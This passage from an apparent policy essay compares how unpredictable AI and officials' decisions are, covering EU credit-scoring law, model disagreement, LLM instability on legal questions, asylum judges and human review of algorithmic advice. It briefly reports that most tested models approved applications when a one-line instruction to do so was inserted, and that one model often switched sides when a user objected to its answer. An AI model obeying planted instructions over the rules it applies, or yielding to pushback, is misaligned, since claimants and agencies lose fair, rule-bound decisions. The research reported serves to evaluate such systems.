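The same rule would produce better information about agencies than about companies. An agency can ask experienced officials to decide a sample of refused claims again, because the law defines the right answer, but a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg would accept approximate figures, and they point out that anyone can compare results across groups without knowing which decisions were correct. They would treat a failure to produce any error profile as a bad sign in itself.

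An error profile would also fail to identify the people Creel and Hellman worry about, such as Juan, because error rates would not show that his outcome depended on which model someone happened to buy.

### What EU law already demands of credit scorers

European law already gives people some of these protections against companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both public authorities and private companies. Its Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

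The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what it knew about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

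The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges worried that, under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had worked it out. Their reasoning seems to apply equally to a public agency that buys a risk score and nearly always follows it.

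Article 22 distinguishes between the sectors to some extent through its exceptions, but the basic safeguards are much the same. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract or if the person explicitly consents. An agency deciding on benefits or tax will usually need the third exception, a law that authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. The CJEU said that such a law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result, which is also the minimum under the other two exceptions.

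German law also allows companies to use such scores only if the data are demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. Creel and Hellman think a borrower is not morally owed this. The German court seriously doubted whether the provision was compatible with the GDPR, but the provision shows that a legislature can require a private scorer to be rational.

The second case arose from a much smaller refusal. An Austrian phone company refused a customer, whom the court called CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and said only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

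The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the woman whose credit had been scored had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it had produced her result. The company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that requirement. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which will weigh the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

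On paper, CK has a clearer right to an explanation from a credit company than someone refused by a British official under a statute that does not require reasons. In practice, she won a final judgment in October 2019, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce it because it thought the company had told her enough. More than five years later she was still in court over a €10 phone contract. The rulings also leave a technical difficulty, because it may be hard to summarize the principles that a black-box model applied and be sure that the summary is true.

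### When government buys the decision

Ownership is an even less useful test when a public agency buys its system from a company. Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS, a commercial program, to help sentence a man named Loomis, who argued that its use was unconstitutional. When he asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government's lawyer conceded that taking gender into account could raise "a serious constitutional question", but advised against hearing the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS used gender. The Court declined to hear it.

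In *Procurement as Policy*, Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger (2019) find this shocking. They saw no evidence that Wisconsin had ever discussed how the program should treat gender, and conclude that the state left the choice to the supplier. An elected legislature or an accountable official might have made that choice very differently.

They blame what they call a procurement mindset. Agencies buy software under rules designed to secure a good price and fair competition between suppliers. These purchases are largely exempt from the procedures for making policy, which require agencies to give reasons and hear from the public. A company that loses the bidding can challenge the contract, but the people the software will judge generally cannot. Yet the supplier will choose the model's goal, its data and the balance between its errors if the agency does not.

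The agencies often cannot reconstruct the choices afterwards. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, which used the child-welfare tool, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how to tell whether it had succeeded.

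Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such choices as policy, so that experts examine them and the public can see and dispute them. This would slow purchasing, and some suppliers might refuse to disclose enough. But without it, a strict standard for government would apply to officials who know very little about the system but not to the company that designed it. Richard Sill, a policy analyst at the libertarian Reason Foundation, reaches a similar conclusion from a different political direction. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (2026), he calls for enforceable accountability whether an agency or a supplier runs the AI.

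### Judging the use and not the owner

The standard should probably depend on what a system can do to people rather than on who owns it. The strictest requirements for testing, explanation and correction should apply where people cannot go elsewhere, where they are legally entitled to something or where the decision-maker can compel them. These requirements would cover a credit company whose score settles nearly every loan application. A government agency has a further duty to show that it had legal authority to decide and that it gave each person what they were legally entitled to.

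| Use | Can the person go elsewhere? | What does the law promise her? | What can the decision-maker compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefit | No | The benefit, if she qualifies | Repayment, in some cases |
| Loan from one of many independent banks | Yes | Mainly freedom from discrimination | Little without the courts |
| Credit score that most banks follow | Hardly | In the EU, an explanation and a way to challenge it | Nothing directly |
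| Hiring software shared across an industry | Hardly | Mainly freedom from discrimination | Nothing directly |
| Moderation on a dominant social network | Only to a smaller audience | Varies by country | Removal of posts and accounts |
| Forecasting which buses need repair | Nobody is refused | Nothing | Nothing |

Social networks are perhaps the hardest commercial case. They decide what billions of people may say in public. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained language models to detect toxic posts and found that the verdict on about 30 per cent of the texts could change with the random number that started the training. Human rights treaties protect free expression, but they mainly bind states, so a person whose post is removed usually has to rely on national law or the company's own rules.

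The state may also be responsible for some of the removals. During the second round of Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the electoral court gave companies one hour to remove certain content. Gomez and colleagues say that such deadlines push companies towards automated moderation. The company then decides which posts to remove, but it does so quickly and by machine partly because a public body set a short deadline.

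Many government uses of AI involve no comparable power. A transport authority that predicts which buses will break down can tolerate much unpredictability if the predictions save money and mechanics still do the required safety checks. Sill likewise separates routine, well-defined tasks from decisions about people's rights, benefits or safety. But the boundary depends on what people do with the output. New York's MyCity chatbot only gave information, but a business owner who relied on what it said about taking workers' tips could have broken the law.

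## How much AI decisions vary, compared with officials' decisions

A person who could not foresee an AI decision has a weaker complaint if officials' decisions would have been just as hard to predict. To compare them, we can measure how often each result changes when the facts of the case stay the same. For prediction models, part of the answer can be calculated.

### How far two equally accurate models can disagree

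Suppose an agency has two models that answer yes or no, and each is right about 80 per cent of people. When both are right about someone, they give the same answer. They also give the same answer when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. They therefore disagree only about people whom exactly one of them gets wrong. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both models are wrong about a share b of people, then

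disagreement = (e₁ − b) + (e₂ − b) = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

The models disagree most when they never make the same mistake. Then b is zero, and they disagree on 20 + 20 = 40 per cent of people. If they make exactly the same mistakes, b is 20 per cent and they never disagree. An agency that knows only that both models are 80 per cent accurate cannot tell where between 0 and 40 per cent their rate of disagreement lies.

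Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove a general version in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. If the best model has an error rate of R and another model's is at most ε higher, the two can disagree about at most a 2R + ε share of the people. They also give an example that reaches this limit. It has 100 people in four groups of 25, one for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. The right answer is yes only for people with exactly one of the facts. A model that can only add up weights for the two facts gets at most three groups right, and four such models do this. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and the answer for each of the 100 people depends on which of the four is used.

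Real models usually share many of their mistakes. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a finding that two models trained independently in the same way disagree about as often as either one is wrong. Two models that are each 80 per cent accurate would then disagree on about 20 per cent of people and, by the formula, share about half their errors.

Marx and colleagues measured how much the predictions of similarly accurate models differed in eight American criminal justice datasets. In data on people whom COMPAS had scored, the best simple model was wrong about 33 per cent of them, so a model one percentage point less accurate could in theory have given different predictions for about 66 per cent. The most different such model they found did so for about 17 per cent. However, 44 per cent of people would have received a different prediction from at least one such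 model. That share ranged from 4 to 53 per cent across the eight datasets, and it could differ greatly between racial groups. In one dataset on violent crime, it was 73 per cent for African-Americans and 37 per cent for white people.

An agency can easily miss this disagreement. When the researchers looked for rival models only by varying some ordinary training settings, the figure fell from 44 per cent to 10 per cent. A developer who tries a few alternatives and finds little disagreement therefore can't conclude that little exists.

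Prison staff in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) trained alternatives to RisCanvi on records of about 17,500 releases. Models of similar accuracy agreed far more often than they would in the worst case. Where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of them assigns.

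That policy resolves a prisoner's complaint that a different model would have helped him. But it flags only the people whom every model flags, so it misses at least as many future reoffenders as any single model would. Outside auditors had already found that RisCanvi missed many. A benefits agency could similarly pay anyone whom at least one good model would approve, but it would make more wrongful payments. The policy cannot work for social housing or anything else in fixed supply.

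Disagreement between models matters less if officials correct for it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested whether reviewers do this in college admissions, by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer saw.

### The same language model, asked again

A language model can give opposite answers when asked the same question more than once. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), using models that are long out of date. They took 500 federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, so competent lawyers had already disagreed about each question. They had a model condense each case into five paragraphs and change the names, then asked three leading models each question 20 times in identical words. Claude 3.5 gave opposite answers to 10.6 per cent of the questions,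 GPT-4o to 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 per cent.

Those percentages can make the models seem less consistent than they are, because a question counted as unstable if even one answer in 20 was different. With one different answer, two runs picked at random would disagree only 10 per cent of the time. A disproportionate number of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini were close to that minimum. It is more surprising that the answers varied at all, because the researchers had turned off the random draw as far as the suppliers' settings allowed. They suggest that tiny rounding differences between a supplier's servers may be responsible. An agency that rents a model cannot assume that turning off the random draw will make the model's answers repeatable.

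*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each model read the facts and an argument for each side, then decided who should win. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 18 per cent of trials for the large commercial models, and in 58 per cent for one small model.

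Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. When Suttle and Lillis left out the arguments, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 per cent of the time. If its answers varied as much with arguments, two runs in the same order would disagree between 8 and 15 per cent of the time, depending on how evenly the unusual answers were spread across the cases. Its decision changed in 11 per cent of trials after the swap, which is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given more time to reason, gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, so on the same assumption two runs would disagree at most 6 per cent of the time. Its decision changed in 18 per cent of trials after the swap, and the order of the arguments is the likely reason.

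The quality of the advocacy also affected the result. Four models of differing ability, three of which also served as judges, wrote the arguments, and the researchers assigned them to the two sides at random. When the large commercial models judged, the strongest writer beat the weakest about 66 to 79 per cent of the time. Some of this effect is desirable, because a hearing would be pointless if good arguments made no difference. But each writer had the better side equally often, so the gap reflects cases in which the outcome depended on who wrote the argument. Claimants who cannot afford a good lawyer have the same problem before human judges.

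In another test, models saw only the argument against the decision they had already reached. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11 to 18 per cent of trials when it read the argument afresh, but in 55 to 66 per cent when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in about 10 per cent of trials either way. An official using a chat window may therefore get a different recommendation simply by objecting to the first.

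When a model ranks people for scarce help, its results can be inconsistent in two ways. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) had three models compare homeless households, and emergency patients, two at a time. Within a run, a model might put Ann ahead of Bob, Bob ahead of Carl and Carl ahead of Ann, which no ranking can satisfy. It might also produce a coherent ranking that changes on every run. A program that shuffled everyone at random would have only the second fault, but its rankings would be worthless. Llama's comparisons had the fewest contradictions within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs, so an agency that checked for only one fault would choose a different model depending on which one it checked.

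### Ordinary complaints and clear rules

Split appeals are a severe test, and most agency decisions are more routine. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used 1,000 complaints that American consumers had made about financial companies. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and locations, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a remedy without money and a payment. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time, depending on the system.

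That sounds low partly because few complaints won money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it in 8.6 per cent of cases, and its decisions on two versions of the same complaint differed 3.8 per cent of the time. In half of those pairs, or 1.9 per cent of all comparisons, the first version won and the second lost. So a complaint that won money in one style had about a 22 per cent chance (1.9 ÷ 8.6) of losing it in another. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 28 per cent.

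Priest also edited the facts, for example by adding a documented bank error that had cost the customer money. These edits shifted the decisions by 49 to 387 times the largest average gap between groups of writers. This is good evidence that the systems responded to the facts and did not strongly favour one group. Wording could still have decided many cases, because the average gap stays small if a style helps some complaints and hurts others.

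Some of the rewrites changed a fact despite the instructions. Two outside models checked a sample of the rewritten complaints. One flagged a material change in 3.3 per cent of them and the other in 11.7 per cent. Leaving out the flagged versions reduced the disagreement by less than a tenth, so the changed facts are unlikely to explain most of it.

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) looked at cases that have one correct answer under the rules. In one, a lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672. Some versions of the file included a moving story about hardship and danger, and others a passage of similar length about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden. Across nine cases and eight models, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Individual decisions still differed in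 2.9 per cent of matched pairs, but almost as many of these changes helped the applicant as hurt her.

In a further test of five immigration rules, emotional stories raised approvals by an average of 0.8 points. For the deadline for claiming asylum, the rise was zero, even when the applicant described torture. Vaguer rules may be more vulnerable to such stories. When a student had to show "substantial progress", an emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, but the sample was so small that the true effect could be anything from −1.5 to 17.9.

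AI decisions can be consistent and still be wrong. When Chun and Elkins changed a decisive fact, the models responded correctly at least 97 per cent of the time in four financial and medical cases, but only about half the time in two cases about students' documents. Seven of the eight models also followed a one-line instruction to approve the application regardless of the rules. An applicant who slipped that line into a form would do much better than one who made an emotional appeal.

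### Why hard judgments are less stable

Much of the difference between these results comes from how clear-cut the cases are. Suppose a language model approves a particular file with probability p each time it runs. The chance that two runs disagree is 2p(1 − p), which is about 2 per cent if the applicant clearly qualifies and p is 0.99, but nearly 50 per cent if the case is close and p is 0.55. Similarly, a small change such as reordering two paragraphs alters the decision only when the case is already close.

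A few close cases can therefore produce most of the instability. If 5 per cent of an agency's files were close in this sense and the rest were clear, two runs would disagree on 4.4 per cent of all files, and more than half of those disagreements would be over the close ones.

The content of the answers fits this explanation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked a legal expert to read pairs of opposite answers from the same model, and the expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. One question was about a limit on commercial speech. Such a limit is lawful only if it is no more extensive than necessary. The models concluded in some runs that the limit met this standard and in others that it did not, and two judges could easily disagree in the same way.

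An agency could use this by running each file several times and sending those with differing answers to an official. This would be a sensible but incomplete precaution. Instability was only weakly correlated across the three models (0.12 to 0.18), so differing answers may reflect a quirk of the model rather than a hard case. The check would also miss every file on which the model was consistently wrong. Clear rules make answers repeatable but not necessarily sensible, as Danielle Johnson's benefit payments showed.

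### Asylum judges

Anyone seeking asylum in the United States has to show a well-founded fear of persecution, a standard that leaves a lot to judgment. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared how often immigration judges granted asylum between 2000 and 2004. Among 23 Miami judges who had each heard at least 50 Colombian applicants, the rates ranged from 5 to 88 per cent. Because courts assign judges at random, they concluded that the assignment was often the most important moment in a case. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, later found rates from 23 to 83 per cent among New York judges.

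Auerbach and Sobel (2026) argue in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* that these gaps do not prove what people think they prove. The judges may have had different cases. Some judges are more likely to hear certain types of cases, such as those involving children, and two judges who served in different years could not have been given the same applicant. A grant rate also does not show which applicants a judge would accept. Two judges who each grant asylum to half of their applicants might agree about every case or about none.

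The gap between two judges' grant rates on comparable cases still sets a minimum for how often they disagree. If two judges faced the same cases and granted 30 and 50 per cent of them, they would disagree about at least 20 per cent and could disagree about as many as 80 per cent. The Miami judges who granted 5 and 88 per cent would disagree about at least 83 per cent if they faced the same applicants, but they are the extremes of a group of 23, so the gap between them is a poor guide to how often a typical pair would disagree.

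Auerbach and Sobel compared the judge assigned to each application filed between May 2007 and September 2014 with another judge who was holding hearings in the same court on the same day. About 92,000 cases had such a second judge. Nobody can observe what the second judge would have decided, so they estimated it from that judge's decisions in similar cases. Their preferred estimate is that two judges would agree in 78.2 per cent of cases. It assumes that evidence missing from the records, such as the strength of a person's testimony, influences judges about as much as the recorded facts do. Without that assumption, the rate of agreement could be anywhere from 62.7 to 88.4 per cent.

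They conclude that earlier work exaggerated the problem. Six of New York's 20 busiest judges were outliers, but most of their colleagues were fairly close together, and judges in the other courts differed less. The correction is fair, but agreement of 78 per cent still means that more than one case in five depends on the judge. Only about 30 per cent of applications succeeded, so the calculation used above for consumer complaints suggests that roughly 37 per cent of people who would win before one judge would lose before another.

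Two features of the data may also make judges seem to agree more than they do. First, judges will often agree by chance when most applications fail. In West Los Angeles, where 8.8 per cent of applications succeeded, two judges who each granted that share at random would agree 84 per cent of the time. Second, the study counted withdrawn, abandoned and otherwise closed cases as "not granted". There was a good reason to include them, since the choice of judge may affect whether someone gives up. But only 10 per cent of applications ended in a formal denial, so much of the measured agreement concerns cases in which no judge ruled on the person's fear of persecution.

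### Size

The results are easier to compare as the share of cases that would come out differently after one change.

| What changes | Type of case | Different result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction model, to its most different close rival | Rearrest | 17% | Marx and colleagues |
| The story added to the file | Clear rules | 2.9% | Chun and Elkins |
| The writing style | Consumer complaints | 2.6–6.3% | Priest |
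| The order of the arguments, for large commercial models | Split appeals | 11–18% | Suttle and Lillis |
| The language model, among three older ones | Split appeals | 21–30% | Blair-Stanek and Van Durme |
| The judge | Asylum | About 22%, possibly 12–37% | Auerbach and Sobel |

Replacing one judge with another is most like replacing one language model with another, and on hard questions, two judges' decisions differ about as much as two models' answers. Running one model twice is more like asking the same judge on a different day, which the asylum figures do not measure. None of these studies gave the same files to officials and models, so the table cannot show which would vary more in a particular agency. Suppliers have released newer models since these tests, so an agency would need to measure the variation in the model it intends to use.

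Even so, an agency would probably reduce variation by replacing hundreds of officials with a single fixed model. Differences between decision-makers would disappear, leaving only the model's own instability. But any mistake the model makes consistently will fall on the same people every time, which is the pattern Creel and Hellman object to.

### Visibility

Variation is much easier to measure in AI decisions than in officials' decisions. An agency can run the same file through an AI system 20 times in an afternoon and count how often it gets each answer. An asylum applicant's case goes to only one judge, so Auerbach and Sobel had to make many assumptions and still ended up with a range of 26 percentage points.

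The person affected may be better off with the judge. People in deportation proceedings usually learn the judge's name before their first hearing, and some may use it to decide whether to claim asylum. Auerbach and Sobel excluded these claims from their analysis for this reason. A judge's record gives a lawyer at least a crude guide to the likely outcome. Someone whose claim goes through a language model has no equivalent unless the agency publishes its test results. Even then, she would learn only how often the model's answers vary, and couldn't tell whether they varied in her case.

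### Correctability

When prediction models disagree, developers can use the disagreement to improve them. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes a method for models that give probabilities. If one model puts a group's average risk at 30 per cent and another puts it at 50, at least one is wrong, so the developer checks what happened to people in the group and corrects a model that was wrong. Each correction improves accuracy by at least a minimum amount, so the process has to end. The example with four groups of 25 shows how large the gain can be, because a model that used the two facts in combination would get all 100 people right.

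The method needs outcomes to check against, but an asylum court rarely learns whether a person it sent home was persecuted. The method also cannot help people whose true risk is very close to the cut-off, because two excellent models may place them on opposite sides of it.

Language models' decisions have proved harder to stabilise. Priest tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. With GPT-4o-mini, this removed most of the average gap between writers of different education and class, but individual decisions did not become detectably more stable. Taking a majority vote over three styles reduced disagreement about money only from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

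An agency could save the model's first answer and return it whenever the same file came back. The system would then look perfectly consistent to claimants, even though the saved answer would depend on chance as much as an unsaved one. Submitting the same file repeatedly to a live system is therefore weak evidence of whether the model's answers vary, unless the tester knows that the model generated a new answer each time.

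Variation in officials' decisions is also difficult to correct, but managers can start with the outliers. The six in New York can be identified and asked to explain their decisions, which a court could review. But their independence limits what anyone can order them to do, and the review would take far longer than changing a language model's settings. An agency can also test a new setting on thousands of old files before using it on anyone's claim.

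## Whether human review absorbs the unpredictability

Many people would accept an unpredictable system in government only if an official makes the final decision. They expect the official to notice and correct strange recommendations, so that nobody's benefit depends on which model the agency bought or which answer it gave that day. This works only if officials base their decisions more on the case than on the tool's output. Researchers can test this by changing the output for the same case and checking whether the decision changes.

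### The admissions experiment

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, by Hansol Lee and colleagues, reports a study of admissions at a highly selective American university. In the 2021–22 cycle, admissions officers had fewer standardised test results to consider and more applications to read. The university gave them a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two models to produce the score, using the same method and the same kinds of information, but trained one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The second did slightly better in tests, but its older data might have been a worse guide to the new applicants, so neither was clearly preferable.

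The models gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. Where the scores differed, the average gap was about two steps on the ten-step scale. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score to show the officers, who did not know which model it came from. This random choice separated the effect of the score from the strength of the application. Comparing high-scoring applicants with low-scoring ones would not have done so, because strong applications both score well and impress officers.

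| Applicants on whom the models disagreed | Number | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.23) |
| Second model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.56 (−0.34 to 1.46) |
| All | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.42 (−0.23 to 1.07) |

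The overall difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it was real, then of the roughly 7,150 applicants whose lower score the officers saw, about 30 lost a place because of it. At the top of the interval, the number would be about 75, and the higher score would have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter, from 4 per cent to 5. The experiment rules out a large effect on admissions overall, but the effect could still matter to an individual applicant.

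The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, though it should have if officers were relying on the score. It was also close to zero among applicants whom at least one model scored 9 or 10. But that group had only 3,561 applicants, and the published figures imply an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way.

Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers ignored the scores or took them seriously while allowing for small differences. The distinction is important for an agency because officials who ignore a tool protect people from all of its arbitrariness but gain nothing from its accuracy. An agency that buys a model because it makes better decisions than staff do will want staff to follow it, and the more they follow it, the more of its arbitrariness they will pass on.

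The setting also favoured independent judgement. The officers were experienced professionals who read essays and recommendation letters. The score was a rough guide to where to spend their attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. Because an admissions office is assembling a class, its decisions have no single right answer, unlike those of a benefits office, where a claimant either meets the legal conditions or does not. The experiment therefore does not show whether the officers decided well. It also does not show how having a score affected their decisions, because they saw one for every applicant.

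### Caseworkers with a fallible chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested people whose work is closer to that of a benefits office. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for public benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp programme. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had prepared correct and incorrect suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

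The chatbot helped on average. Caseworkers on their own got 49 per cent of the questions right, and those with the most accurate chatbots got 76 per cent. But on the 35 questions for which the researchers had used incorrect suggestions, accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion shown. Caseworkers got 38 per cent of these questions right without help, 73 per cent with a correct suggestion and about 19 per cent with an incorrect one.

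If a language model answered one of these questions correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, the caseworkers' accuracy would drop by 54 percentage points. They would therefore pass on slightly more than half of the change in the model's answers, whereas the admissions officers passed on almost none.

Some caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would have got right without help. On the easiest questions, accuracy fell from 75 per cent without a suggestion to about 30 per cent with a wrong one, though there were only four such questions. Caseworkers also failed to follow some correct suggestions, getting only 65 per cent of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

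They could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it had been was 0.04, close to zero. They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and how often they agreed did not vary noticeably with the chatbot's quality. An official with a legal duty to inquire into a tool's reliability would therefore need test results, because she may learn very little about its reliability from using it.

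The task was harder than ordinary work in one way, because the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas at work they could open the policy manual. The caseworkers also advise applicants across many programmes and do not decide claims. A government eligibility officer who specialises in food stamps would probably resist more of the wrong suggestions.

### Missing the worst mistakes

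In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that reviewers were less likely to correct large errors than small ones. This matters because a reviewer who missed small errors might still be useful if she caught the large ones. The 292 participants, more than half of them students at a Swiss technical university, predicted how American high school students had scored in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to accept the recommendation, and others could change it.

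Those who could change the recommendation did so 63 per cent of the time, so they were not just approving whatever they saw. Their changes made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile ranks. They changed 60 per cent of the least accurate quarter of recommendations, compared with 64 per cent of the rest, and made smaller changes to that quarter (9.6 ranks against 11.3). Yet they were more confident in their final predictions than the people who could not change the recommendation.

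The likely explanation is that participants had only the facts the model had used. A student who does much better than her profile suggests will surprise a person as well as a model, so nothing participants saw would have warned them that the recommendation was bad. The experiment is limited as evidence about experienced officials, but it is a good reason not to expect much from an official who sees only the model's inputs.

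### Why a recommendation is hard to refuse

Kentucky's bail system shows that the form of a tool's output can matter as much as its content. After an arrest, a court employee phones a judge, describes the case and the defendant, and gets a decision within minutes about whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. By early 2011, judges could hear whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release defendants rated low or moderate risk without requiring money.

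The checklist stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant whose rating they already knew. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation still increased releases without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The estimate accounts for the law also making judges consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

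Albright thinks the likely reason is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the decision looks less like her own mistake when the state recommended it. The same incentive would affect a benefits official. If she approves a claim against the system's advice and it turns out to be fraudulent, she will have to explain herself, but she is much less likely to have to explain a wrongful refusal that the system recommended.

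The Kentucky checklist also had the kind of arbitrary cutoff that human review is supposed to soften. A defendant with 13 points counted as moderate risk and got the recommendation, while one with 14 counted as high risk and did not. The judge heard only the category, so she could not tell how close the two were. Still, the legislature wanted more people released, so judges who followed its recommendation were doing what it intended. Albright's results show that recommendations influence judges, but not that judges copied the checklist's errors.

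Overriding a tool more often would not necessarily help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges who departed from an algorithm's advice did worse than the algorithm when they did so. For a yes-or-no decision, overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. A judge who reverses 100 recommendations and is right about 40 corrects 40 mistakes and makes 60 new ones.

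### Corrections in Allegheny County

Staff at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline seem to have done better. They use the county's family screening tool to help decide which reports it should investigate. Lee and colleagues summarise two studies of this kind of work. In one, Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation would have been 20 per cent if the algorithm had decided alone, but was 9 per cent under the workers' decisions. In the other, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the family's risk, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

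The finding about incorrect scores is more relevant to unpredictability because it shows that workers noticed something wrong in individual cases. A narrower racial gap may be desirable, but it does not show that decisions became more accurate. Discretion can also widen such gaps. In an earlier analysis, Albright found that Kentucky judges set harsher bail than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

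A hotline worker can consider the caller's allegation as well as the score. Similarly, in a trial at Georgia State University that Lee and colleagues also describe, researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the steps advisers took to help students plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked.

### What separates these settings

| Setting | What the reviewer had besides the tool | What it took to disagree | What happened |
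|---|---|---|---|
| College admissions | Essays, letters and background | Nothing, since the score recommended no decision | A higher score changed admissions by about 0.4 percentage points |
| Food stamp questions | Her own knowledge | Choosing another answer | A correct suggestion instead of a wrong one changed accuracy by 54 points |
| Maths score predictions | The same facts as the model | Changing a number already filled in | Reviewers corrected the worst errors least |
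| Kentucky bail | An account of the case by phone | Giving a brief reason | The recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% near the cut-off |
| Child-abuse hotline | The allegation | Sometimes a supervisor's approval | Workers followed incorrect scores less often |

Independent information probably matters most. Admissions officers and hotline workers had it, and they were the least likely to pass on a tool's errors or quirks. Expertise alone seems insufficient, because the Los Angeles caseworkers averaged four years' experience and still followed wrong suggestions on easy questions. Formal authority to override also explains less than one might expect. Kentucky judges could override with only a few words, while hotline workers resisted bad scores despite a more demanding procedure.

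The effect of time pressure is harder to judge. Kentucky's judges decided in minutes, but the admissions officers were also under pressure from a rising number of applications. The settings differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot separate the effects of each factor. That would require experiments that change one condition at a time.

In one such experiment, reported in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants had to identify which legal provision applied to illegal online content. Some had conventional AI assistance with an explanation. Others had "evaluative AI", which generally means setting out evidence for and against the possible answers instead of arguing for one. When the AI was wrong, the evaluative version raised the share of correct answers by 28 percentage points. A benefits agency could do something similar by having a language model list the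 evidence on each side of a claim without recommending an outcome.

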